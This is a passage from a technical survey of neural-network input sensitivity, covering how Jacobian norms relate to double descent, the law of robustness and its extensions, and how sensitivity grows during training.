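Sensitivity also rises and falls as a network grows wider while the labels stay the same. The table gives the largest Jacobian norm for networks that Khromov and Singh trained on CIFAR-10 without label noise, using one random seed.

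| Channels in the first layer | Parameters | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

For a network trained with cross-entropy, the interpolation threshold is expected where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, here at a width of 11 or 12. The Jacobian norm peaks just below that width, at about seven times its value in the widest network.

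On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20, the average spectral norm of the input Jacobian, the largest such norm and the product of the layers' norms all rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, as did the test loss. These results are averages over four seeds. Fully connected networks and vision transformers showed similar trends.

The pattern also appears with a squared-error loss. This matters because cross-entropy lets logits grow without limit, so a peak could come from networks near the threshold having larger logits. Squared error ties the outputs to fixed targets, so networks that fit their training data equally well have outputs of the same size on that data, and differences in scale cannot be the whole explanation. With squared error, the expected threshold moves to the number of examples times the number of classes, which for the small dataset MNIST1D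 is 40,000 parameters instead of 4,000.

Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s of every width from 1 to 64, with up to 20% of the labels wrong and without weight decay or batch normalization. They measured the threshold as the smallest width at which a network classifies every training image correctly. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, this was 14 for the convolutional networks and 5 for the ResNets. At these widths, the two very different architectures have similar numbers of parameters, about 76,000 and 69,000, or roughly 1.5 and 1.4 per training image.

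The root mean square of the spectral norm over the training images peaked near the threshold and fell beyond it. The same happened in vision transformers, and when the researchers computed the norm at test images or at random noise far from any data. The product of the layer norms followed the same pattern. Wide networks thus seem to be less sensitive everywhere, not only around the examples they have fitted.

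Their results on machine translation are weaker evidence, because they differentiated the loss there instead of the model's outputs. The gradient of the loss is a sum of the logits' gradients weighted by the prediction errors, so it shrinks as the errors shrink. Wider models fit their training data more closely, and this alone could lower the loss gradient at widths past the threshold.

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18s with widths from 1 to 128 on CIFAR-10, three times each, and measured geometric complexity at the end of training. Geometric complexity and test loss both followed a double descent curve as width increased. Plotted against geometric complexity instead of width, test loss formed a U-shaped curve.

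Test loss and geometric complexity can each show double descent in width and still form a U when plotted against each other. As the networks widen, geometric complexity at first rises while the test loss falls, which traces the left arm of the U. Near the interpolation threshold both rise, tracing the right arm, and then both fall back along it. If the path down coincides with the path up, test loss depends on width only through geometric complexity, and it follows the U-shaped curve that classical theory describes for capacity.

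The plot supports this only loosely. Dherin and colleagues describe the curve as noisy, and they drew it by fitting a polynomial with seven coefficients to fewer than 20 averages (and to the individual runs). The plot also uses test loss, which grows with the size of the logits, as geometric complexity does, so the right arm of the curve could look cleaner than it would with test error.

### Does lower sensitivity cause the second descent?

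One simple case can be solved exactly. A linear model f(x) = w·x is fit by least squares to 100 examples, using the shortest w when several fit perfectly. Each example has p independent standard Gaussian inputs and a label that is standard Gaussian noise unrelated to them. The Jacobian is w. The best prediction is always 0, so the model's expected squared distance from it at a new input is ‖w‖². By standard results on Gaussian matrices, ‖w‖² averages p/(99 − p) for p below 99 and 100/(p − 101) for p above 101.

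| Number of inputs p | Fits every label? | Average ‖w‖², which is also the excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 0.11 |
| 50 | no | 1.02 |
| 90 | no | 10 |
| 110 | yes | 11.1 |
| 200 | yes | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.11 |

The models with 10 and 1,000 inputs are equally insensitive, although only the 1,000-input model has memorized the noise. It can do so with gentle slopes because its examples lie about 45 apart and it has many directions in which to separate them.

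Here sensitivity equals test error, but only because the inputs vary equally in all directions. Photographs don't vary this way, so part of a classifier's Jacobian norm may reflect sensitivity to changes that don't occur in test images.

For neural networks, Khromov and Singh offer an argument from the variance part of the test error. Let ζ stand for the random seed, C_ζ for the Lipschitz constant of the network trained with that seed, and C̄ for the constant of the average of all these networks. Up to notation, they show that

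$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_\zeta\, f(x)\;\le\;3\big(\bar C^2+\overline{C_\zeta^2}\big)\,\mathbb{E}_x\|x\|^2+\text{const}$$

where the bar over C_ζ² denotes an average over seeds. To obtain a bound of this form, compare one network with the average network by way of the input 0. Their difference at x is the change in the one network from 0 to x, plus their difference at 0, minus the change in the average network from 0 to x. The square of a sum of three terms is at most three times the sum of their squares, and each change is at most a Lipschitz constant times ‖x‖.

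The inequality is only an upper bound. Smaller Lipschitz constants lower the limit on the variance but need not lower the variance itself, and a large constant at the threshold does not force the variance to be large there. The bound is also very loose. If CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 28, the widest network in the first table of norms, whose constant is at least 106, has a variance limit of at least 26 million. That would allow the logits to differ between seeds by about 5,000, when logits are usually in the tens.

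Khromov and Singh compared the bound with the measured variance of fully connected networks on MNIST1D, over four seeds, and found that the two curves had similar shapes as width increased. However, they replaced the true constants with estimates, and when those estimates are lower bounds on the constants, the result is no longer guaranteed to bound the variance. The comparison is therefore best read as another correlation. They also note that a matching lower bound on the variance is missing.

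The paper's grid includes networks trained on completely shuffled labels. These labels carry no information about the images, so a network of any width should classify about 10% of the test images correctly. Yet the Jacobian norm rose and then fell as width increased, as it did at every other noise level. So lower sensitivity alone does not produce a second descent in test error. The labels must also contain a true pattern that the smoother network can follow between the mislabeled examples it has memorized.

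Several other quantities peak at the same width as sensitivity, so they are competing measures. Gamba and colleagues found that, in almost every layer, the distance the weights moved from their initial values, relative to the size of those values, peaked near the threshold. So did the noise in the training gradients and the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. They suggest that wide networks fit the data quickly, move little from a nearly constant starting function, and so stay smooth even far from the data. On this account, the small movement causes the low sensitivity, and both accompany the better test error.

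Changing sensitivity directly would be a stronger test than adding more widths. Khromov and Singh report that enforcing a smaller Lipschitz constant can reduce the peak in both the Lipschitz bounds and the test loss. This is the best evidence so far that sensitivity partly causes the peak in test loss, although such a constraint also changes how closely the network can fit wrong labels. The law of robustness gives a theoretical reason to expect some of the fall in sensitivity with width, because it sets a lower limit on the sensitivity of a network that fits noisy data, and this limit falls as the network grows.

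### Telling the two kinds of low sensitivity apart

Someone comparing networks of different widths can measure how much label noise each has memorized by deliberately flipping a few percent of the training labels and recording the wrong labels. After training, the share of flipped examples for which a network predicts the recorded wrong label shows how much of the noise it has memorized.

| Jacobian norm, compared with other widths | Flipped labels memorized | Likely state |
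|---|---|---|
| Low | few | The network is too small to fit the errors, or training stopped too early |
| High | most or all | The network is near the interpolation threshold |
| Low | all | The network is well past the threshold |

The share should come from the same checkpoint as the norm. If the norm is taken at the best test accuracy and the share at the end of training, a network that had not yet memorized anything when its norm was measured would look like a smooth interpolator.

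## How smooth a network of a given size can be: the law of robustness

Wide networks can memorize wrong labels with gentler slopes than networks near the interpolation threshold. The law of robustness limits how gentle those slopes can be for a network of a given size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples, each with d input values, must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(nd/p). Fitting the examples takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as n and d grow takes roughly nd, or d times as many.

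### The theorem

The theorem applies to functions with a single output, squared-error loss and labels between −1 and 1. It has four main assumptions.

1. The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which smooth functions hardly vary.
3. The function belongs to a class with p real parameters. The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly at every input.
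4. The labels are noisy. The noise level σ², which is the average variance of the label given the input, is above zero.

Suppose a function in the class has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε, for some ε > 0. Then, with high probability over the draw of the examples,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where ≳ hides a constant and a logarithmic factor. The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so it does not matter how training selects one. The factor 1/σ also requires d to be large compared with L²σ²/ε², where L is the Lipschitz constant. Without that condition, ε takes the place of ε/σ.

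No predictor can have an expected squared error below σ² on new examples, so a function with a lower training error has memorized some of the noise. If the labels are random signs, σ² is 1. If the input determines the sign except for a 2% chance of a flip, σ² is 4 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.078. A function that fits every label exactly has ε = σ², so the factor ε/σ equals σ. The bound with a 2% chance of a flip is therefore 28% of the bound for random labels.

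Isoperimetry means that there is a constant c such that, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

The Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d in each coordinate satisfies this with c = 1. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere also satisfies it, with a constant that does not depend on d. Under both distributions, an input has a length of about 1, and f typically differs from its mean by about L/√d. For d = 784 and L = 5, that is about 0.18. Bubeck and Sellke also allow a mixture of such distributions, for example one for each class of image.

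### Why the bound holds

The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are random signs and f must fit them exactly. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. Its mean lies at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. Suppose it is +1. By isoperimetry, f reaches +1 at a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the labels are +1, and f has to reach +1 at every one of those inputs, so the probability that f fits the data is at most about

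$$\Big(2\,e^{-d/(2cL^2)}\Big)^{n/2}$$

which is roughly exp(−nd/L²) if we ignore constants in the exponent. Take inputs with MNIST's dimensions (n = 60,000 and d = 784), c = 1 and L = 5. The probability for a single input is about 3 in ten million, and for 30,000 inputs it is about 10 to the power −195,000.

A class with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replace the class with a finite net, a list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε/8 of one on the list at every input. Replacing a function with its neighbour on the list changes the mean squared error by at most ε/2. A list of (1 + 60WJ/ε)^p functions is long enough, where W is the diameter of the parameter set and J is the largest ratio of output change to parameter change. The logarithm of the list's length is p log(1 + 60WJ/ε).

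The last step is a union bound. The probability that any function on the list fits the data is at most the length of the list times the probability for one function, or roughly exp(p − nd/L²) without the logarithmic factor. This is negligible unless p is at least of order nd/L², which means that L must be at least of order √(nd/p) for a fit to be likely. In the MNIST-sized example, suppose that ten values per parameter make a fine enough net. A class with 100,000 parameters then has 10 to the power 100,000 functions on its list, too few for any of them to be likely to fit. With 200,000 parameters, the union bound no longer rules out a fit.

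For labels that are partly predictable, write y_i = g(x_i) + z_i, where g is the best possible predictor and z_i is the noise. Expanding the square shows that, except for unlikely samples, a function with training error at most σ² − ε must satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,f(x_i)\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

so its outputs have to line up with the noise. A function that strays from its mean by only about L/√d has little room to do this, and the net and the union bound complete the proof as before.

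The law is also the contrapositive of a generalization bound. Bubeck and Sellke show that, for any bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the prediction, the gap between test and training loss over a class of functions with Lipschitz constant at most L is of order L√(p/(nd)), up to logarithmic factors and an added term of order 1/√n. Test error cannot fall below σ², so if the gap is smaller than ε, no function in the class can have a training error below σ² − ε. The bound covers a whole class of functions limited by their Lipschitz constant, as Sterkenburg and colleagues say a theorem about generalization should.

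### The numbers for real datasets

The table gives √(nd/p) for MNIST with ε/σ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The middle column uses the number of pixels for d, and the last column uses a much smaller value, 15.

| Parameters | d = 784 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 21.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.1 |

These figures assume inputs of length about 1 and labels between −1 and 1. MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1 have a length of about 9, so in those units the 6.9 becomes roughly 0.75. The logits of a classifier trained with cross-entropy are also on a different scale from these labels.

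The proven constants make the bound much weaker. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) gives a version with every constant explicit, although he did not try to optimize them. For a network with a million parameters, random labels and c = 1, his bound is below 0.007 instead of 6.9. Two random inputs of length 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, so fitting opposite labels at them already requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4, which is a stronger bound from a simpler argument. The law therefore describes how the required constant scales with n, d and p, but its proven value does not constrain any particular network of this size.

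Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. Because images lie near a data manifold, they hope the law holds with a much smaller effective dimension in place of d. Some support comes from certain positively curved manifolds, which satisfy isoperimetry with their own dimension. They cite published estimates of this dimension that are slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. They warn, however, that a manifold of smaller extent has a higher effective dimension. For example, a sphere of radius r below 1 has an effective dimension of d/r² rather than d.

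For MNIST, they used an experiment by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes to resist adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is about 1 to 10 million. This is closer than the rule of one parameter per example, but the assumed dimension spans a factor of ten. The experiment measured test accuracy under attack, which the law does not cover, and it limited the change to each pixel instead of the length of the whole perturbation.

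Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of input values, which is about 200,000. The networks that people had trained robustly by then had 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke concluded that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

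That conclusion depends almost entirely on the dimension d. With the estimate of d = 40 that they cite, nd is 560 million, a size that existing networks had already reached. The figure of n = 14 million is also the size of the full ImageNet collection. The usual training set has 1.2 million photographs, and using that number would lower all of these figures by a factor of more than ten.

### A bound on the steepest point

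Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law's bound is essentially tight. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function can have a smooth bump of height y_i around each x_i and still have a bounded Lipschitz constant. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, the function can first project the inputs onto a subspace of p/n dimensions. This multiplies the distances between points by about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps have to be steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p), which is the law's rate.

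If the bumps have flat tops, the function's geometric complexity is zero, whatever p is. As with the narrow spikes discussed earlier, the average over the whole data distribution can also be exponentially small, according to Bubeck and Sellke, so the law has to use the supremum.

A small network with a low Jacobian norm at its data points therefore does not violate the law. A network whose empirical lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below √(nd/p) does not violate it either, because the function may be steeper elsewhere. An upper bound below the law's value would show a violation, but the available upper bounds are usually far too loose for this. The falling Jacobian norms that Khromov and Singh, and Gamba and colleagues, measured in wide networks are consistent with the law but do not test it.

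The law also fails without label noise. If y = w·x and w has length 1, a linear model with d parameters fits any number of examples with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For this model √(nd/p) is √n, or 245 for 60,000 examples.

MNIST has few wrong labels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the test error of a reasonably good model, a couple of percent, as the noise level. For a single isoperimetric distribution and 95% confidence, the theorem requires nε² to be at least about 51,000. Since ε is at most 0.078, this takes more than 8 million examples, far more than MNIST has. Bubeck and Sellke believe that some version of the law might hold without noise, but they expect its proof to involve the training algorithm.

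Someone who wants a smooth network of moderate size can also avoid the law by stopping training before the error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point to adversarial training experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping helped.

### Two-layer networks and large weights

The law began as a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) that any network with one hidden layer of k units that fits n random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k). This agrees with the general law, because the network has about kd weights. About n/d units are enough to fit the labels, but the conjecture then implies a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d. Keeping the constant bounded would take about one unit per example.

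One unit per example is also enough. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, Bubeck and colleagues use the network

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n 10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9)$$

Each unit is active only near its own example, where it contributes 10 × 0.1 × y_i = y_i. They also trained networks on random data and estimated the Lipschitz constant by the largest gradient at randomly drawn points. This estimate stayed roughly constant as d grew when the network had n units, and rose about linearly in √d when it had 10n/d units.

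Bubeck and Sellke's theorem establishes this conjecture only for weights of polynomial size, because its proof uses a finite net over the weights, and no finite net can cover an unbounded set. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this restriction for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, with a bound that is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

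His net covers the functions instead of the weights. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a hyperplane. At most points of that hyperplane no other unit bends it, so the jump in slope there equals that unit's coefficient. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a jump in slope larger than 2L, so every coefficient is at most 2L, however large the original weights were. His bound depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes, not the number of units, so duplicate units add parameters without making a smoother fit possible. For smooth activations, the conjecture remains open except at very small widths.

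Without the restriction on weight size, the law fails for three-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke construct one with a single adjustable parameter and a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2) that fits at least three quarters of n random labels, for any n up to 2^d/100. For d = 40, n can be as large as 11 billion. The law would then require a constant of order 660,000, but the network's is of order 250. The example has little bearing on trained networks, because the parameter has to range over an extremely large interval and Bubeck and Sellke could not describe the activation function explicitly.

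For networks with D layers and bounded weights, the proof gives a lower bound of √(nd/(Dp)), because a deep network's output can change faster with its weights, so the proof needs a finer covering of the weight space. If the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most polynomially large, D can be replaced by a logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) gives a lower bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, for networks whose weight vectors have a bounded sum of absolute values. A lower bound that falls with depth allows deeper networks to be smoother but doesn't show that they are.

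The law also applies to pruned networks. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a factor of log p. For the same reason, Bubeck and Sellke conclude that training a large network and distilling it into a small one cannot make the small one much smoother.

### Other data distributions and several outputs

Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a bound of order ε√(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded set. The proof starts from the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most L times the diameter of the set. This gives a concentration inequality without the factor d in the exponent, so the final bound lacks that factor too.

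For MNIST and a million parameters, √(n/p) is 0.24. Wu and colleagues also showed that fitting below the noise level takes at least about nε² parameters. This makes ε√(n/p) at most about 1, so their lower bound never exceeds a constant, up to logarithms.

They read it as a sign that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit, and mention that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. That observation cannot distinguish between the two laws, because Bubeck and Sellke's law would also require 20 parameters per image if the effective dimension were 20.

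Another of their bounds does not depend on p. Among n points in a bounded d-dimensional region, some must lie within a distance of order n^(−1/d) of each other, so any model that fits noisy labels at those points needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). With 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.01 for d = 784 and 3.0 for d = 10, so this bound matters only if the effective dimension is very small.

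The Poincaré inequality, which Munn and colleagues used for geometric complexity, is a weaker assumption than isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke could prove only a weaker bound of order n√d/p under it. Peter recovers √(nd/p) under the same assumption, provided that p times the logarithmic factor is at most 61n, and shows that some limit of this kind is necessary. When d is above 61, his limit excludes the most interesting case, p = nd, where the law first permits a bounded Lipschitz constant.

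Peter also covers functions with K outputs, such as a classifier's logits. The original rate holds for the square root of the summed squared Lipschitz constants of the individual outputs. For the Lipschitz constant of the whole output vector, the bound is lower by a factor of √K, or 3.2 for ten classes, unless the noise is independent of the input. Peter reports that Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) had already extended the law to vector outputs and to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error, but with a bound lower by a factor of K instead of √K.

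### Whether training finds a smooth fit

A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant allows large networks to be smooth but doesn't show that training makes them smooth. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) study whether it does in two models simple enough to solve. They measure the length of the input gradient at a new test example z, multiplied by the length of z so that the result doesn't depend on the input's units. This measure is much closer to the Jacobian norms in earlier sections than a global Lipschitz constant is.

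A random features model is a network with one hidden layer in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training fits only the k output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits all n examples. As k grows, √(nd/k) falls towards zero, so the law soon gives no useful lower bound. But Bombari and colleagues prove that the sensitivity at a test example is at least of order n^(1/6), however large k is. The proof assumes concentrated inputs on a sphere, n well below d^(3/2), and a smooth activation whose average slope over Gaussian inputs is not zero, such as tanh.

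The other model is the neural tangent kernel, which replaces a network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. A very wide network behaves like this model when its weights barely move during training. If the activation is an even function, which gives x and −x the same value, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to logarithms, so the law's necessary condition is also sufficient here.

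The activation also mattered in their experiments. Random features with tanh were considerably more sensitive than those with x², both on Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. These runs can hardly confirm the exponent 1/6, though, because the sample sizes ranged only from 400 to 1,600, and n^(1/6) rises by just 26% over that range.

### Classifiers and the distance to the boundary

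For a classifier, multiplying the logits by a constant changes the Lipschitz constant but no prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace it with class stability S, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider finite classes of two-class classifiers, take p to be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and assume that p is at least n. They also assume isoperimetry and that even the best classifier in the class makes some errors on new data. If a classifier's training error is lower than that minimum by ε, then up to constants

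$$S\;\lesssim\;\max\Big\{\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{d}}\Big\}$$

When the number of parameters p is close to the number of training examples n, inputs lie on average only about 1/√d from the decision boundary, where d is the input dimension. Keeping this distance from shrinking as d grows requires p of order nd.

Such a distance also requires an unusual classifier. The signed distance to the boundary has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so isoperimetry applies to it. If d = 784 and c = 1, a classifier that assigns half of the inputs to each class has an average distance of at most about 0.15, however large the network is. A much larger average is possible only if the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label and makes exceptions around individual training examples. For data that form separate clusters, which von Berg and colleagues say their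 framework can cover, the classifier would have to do this within each cluster.

The extension to infinite classes uses the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant, which is a lower bound on S. The experiments used fully connected networks with widths from 128 to 2,048, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to a training accuracy of at least 99%. Both measures rose with width and followed the trend in test accuracy, while the norms of the weights did not.

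The evidence has two weaknesses. The Lipschitz estimates come from ECLipsE, which computes an upper bound that may be looser at some widths than at others. The fully connected networks reached a test accuracy of only about 50% on CIFAR-10, so the results may not carry over to good classifiers.

### Robust error on new examples

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization, the question of whether a network that resists perturbations of its training examples also resists them on new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, start from a simple inequality. Let the robust error be the mean of the largest squared error within a distance ρ of each input. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lρ over that distance, so if its ordinary training error is E, its robust training error is at most (√E + Lρ)². On new examples, the robust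 error is at least σ². The gap between them is therefore at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{E}+L\rho\big)^2$$

For σ² = 1, E = 0.25, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the gap in robust error is at least 0.51, so fitting noise guarantees a gap when the function is smooth. The gap is at least 0.75 with no perturbation, so the inequality does not show that perturbations make the gap larger.

More and colleagues ask how large L must be for a class of functions to produce such a gap. For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L, they obtain a bound of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues do, which is close to 1 for images unless the effective dimension is small. For only those functions with a small robust error, the bound also depends on ρ and on the size of that error.

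## Following sensitivity during training

Most networks are barely sensitive to their input at the start of training and become more sensitive as they fit their data. A Jacobian norm measured only at the end of training cannot show how much of that increase came from learning the task, from memorizing unusual examples or from larger logits. Separating these causes requires measuring the norm at several points in the same run.

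### Sensitivity before training

Dherin and colleagues measured the geometric complexity of untrained, fully connected networks with 150,528 inputs, 1,000 outputs, 500 units per layer and 1 to 64 layers. They set the biases to zero and drew each layer's weights with a variance of roughly one over the number of inputs to that layer. ReLU networks with more layers started closer to the zero function and had geometric complexity closer to zero. The same happened with Glorot (Xavier) initialization and with inputs a thousand times larger.

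A short calculation explains the effect. Multiplying a vector by a random matrix of this kind changes its expected squared length by the ratio of outputs to inputs. Each ReLU layer then switches off half of its units on average, which halves the expected squared length. Over the whole network the widths cancel, and for k outputs and L weight matrices

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\|_F^2=\frac{k}{2^{L-1}}$$

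With 1,000 outputs, the expected squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at initialization is 1,000 for one weight matrix, about 1 for 11 matrices and about 10⁻¹⁶ for 64, because each added matrix halves it. He initialization doubles the variance of the weights to offset the halving, which makes the expected value 2k at any depth, where k is the number of outputs. Deeper networks therefore start flatter only under some initialization schemes. For a ten-class network, 2k corresponds to a Frobenius norm of about 4.5, which is small compared with the maximum spectral norms above 100 in the trained CIFAR-10 networks of Khromov and Singh.

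The Jacobian norm before training is a poor predictor of the norm after training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D. Their fitted trend implies that, before training, the largest Jacobian norm was about ten times smaller with five hidden layers than with two. After training, it was about six times larger with five.

### How much it grows

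On MNIST1D, Khromov and Singh followed networks with one hidden layer for 83,000 passes through the data (epochs). At a width of 256, the largest Jacobian norm over the training set grew 63-fold and the product of the layer norms grew 66-fold. At a width of 65,536, the largest Jacobian norm grew 40-fold and the product grew 10-fold. The table shows one run at width 256.

| Epoch | Largest Jacobian norm | Multiple of the starting value |
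|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 3.76 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 7.97 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 9.93 | 27 |
| 50,000 | 19.39 | 53 |

In Khromov and Singh's fit, the norm grows roughly as the 0.46th power of the number of epochs from epoch 2,500 onwards, so doubling the training time increases it by about 38%. They describe the norm as saturating late in training, but the fit shows no sign of levelling off.

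They also take the 40-fold growth at width 65,536 to show that even a very wide network ends up far from its initial state. The function does change that much, but the weights may not. If a network starts almost flat, its slope must grow many times over to fit any labels, and in a very wide network this can happen while each weight barely moves.

The largest norm also grew in a Vision Transformer and in ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet. For ResNet50, a trend fitted to the checkpoints from epoch 60 to epoch 90 implies that the largest norm rose by about 22% and the product of the layer norms about 19-fold. A 6% rise in each of 50 layers is enough to produce the 19-fold increase, so this upper bound can climb steeply while the network's behaviour on photographs changes little.

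Gamba and colleagues found that how the norm changes during training depends on the network's width. All of their networks started with a root mean square norm near zero. In networks far too small to fit the data, the norm and the training error both levelled off early, whereas in networks near the interpolation threshold the norm rose steadily. Much wider networks reached zero training error quickly, and their norm then rose only slowly.

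### Three causes of the rise

Some of the growth is unavoidable, because a flat function cannot fit labels that differ. When Dherin and colleagues fitted ten points on a parabola, geometric complexity grew gradually from near zero as the network learned the curve. Any network that learns this curve must end with a geometric complexity near 1.63, the curve's average squared slope. Fitting more data also requires more slope. Khromov and Singh trained the same 256-unit network on 100 to 4,000 examples of MNIST1D, and the largest norm grew as about the 0.37th power of the number of examples, or roughly fourfold over the range.

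Memorization adds to this, most visibly near the interpolation threshold, where networks are still fitting mislabeled examples late in training.

The third cause is the scale of the logits, which training with cross-entropy keeps increasing, though more and more slowly. If the correct logit leads by z, the loss is about e^(−z), and in the simplest case gradient descent raises z at a rate proportional to e^(−z). The lead then grows like the logarithm of training time, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in time.

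In the run above, the norm grew 2.4-fold between epochs 5,000 and 50,000. Scale alone could explain this only if the typical margin at epoch 5,000 was about 1.6, which would mean the classifier still had low confidence. That is possible for a network still fitting its data, but Khromov and Singh did not report the margins needed to check this.

A control run used squared error, which ties the outputs to fixed targets of 0 and 1. The Jacobian norm still increased during training and ended only slightly lower than with cross-entropy, so sensitivity can rise without unlimited logit growth. The control does not show how much of the rise under cross-entropy comes from scale, because the two runs were at different stages. Steady growth began around epoch 2,500 with cross-entropy and around epoch 75,000 with squared error. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the two runs used the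 same learning rate.

Applying the softmax to the cross-entropy network's outputs made its Jacobian norm much smaller, as expected when the softmax saturates. Someone who tracked only the norm after the softmax could conclude that the network was becoming smoother even though its logits were becoming steeper.

### Learning rate times steps

Khromov and Singh also derive a limit on the growth. Let η be the learning rate, B a cap on the length of the loss gradient, and C_θ the fastest rate at which the output changes with the weights. Each step moves the weights by at most ηB, so it changes the output at any input by at most C_θηB. After T steps, two inputs x and x′ therefore satisfy

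$$\|f_T(x)-f_T(x')\|\le 2\,C_\theta B\,\eta T+C_0\|x-x'\|$$

where C₀ is the Lipschitz constant before training. Dividing by r, the largest distance between two inputs, they obtain 2C_θBηT/r + C₀ and conclude that their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to ηT.

They acknowledge that this describes only the upper bound, which can rise over time without the network's sensitivity rising. The division by r is also a mistake. The inequality limits how far apart two outputs can be, so it bounds the function's range but not its slope. The ratio follows only for inputs that are a distance r apart. Two inputs very close together could still have quite different outputs, as on a steep ramp of height 1.

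Experiments do not support treating the limit as a forecast either. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 for 30,000 steps, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2. If the other constants stay the same, the limit is 40 times higher at the top of this range than at the bottom, but the networks trained with higher learning rates ended with lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. All of the networks reached zero training loss.

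The idea that sensitivity depends on how far the weights travel has better support. On MNIST1D, Khromov and Singh found that Adam produced far higher Lipschitz bounds than plain stochastic gradient descent, and that the distance the weights traveled followed a similar trend. *Step by Step* (2025) proves that a decaying learning rate can guarantee a chosen Lipschitz regularity in a two-layer network. If the rates add up to a finite total and the gradients are bounded, the weights can only travel a finite distance.

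*Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks* (Luo, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) models how the product of the layers' spectral norms changes during training. It treats stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate as a continuous-time random process and identifies three forces on each layer's norm.

1. The average gradient pushes the norm up or down, depending on whether it points along the direction that the weight matrix stretches most.
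2. The noise from drawing random batches pushes the norm in the same way, but its average effect is zero.
3. The noise also has a second-order effect, which on average raises the norm, because the spectral norm is a convex function of the matrix. The simplest case is a matrix of zeros, whose norm any noise can only increase.

The third force implies an upward drift unrelated to the task, which should be stronger with smaller, noisier batches. Yet when Dherin and colleagues reduced the batch size, geometric complexity fell. The drift in the upper bound evidently need not appear in the sensitivity at the data. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still describes the evolution during training as an open problem.

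### When generalization comes late

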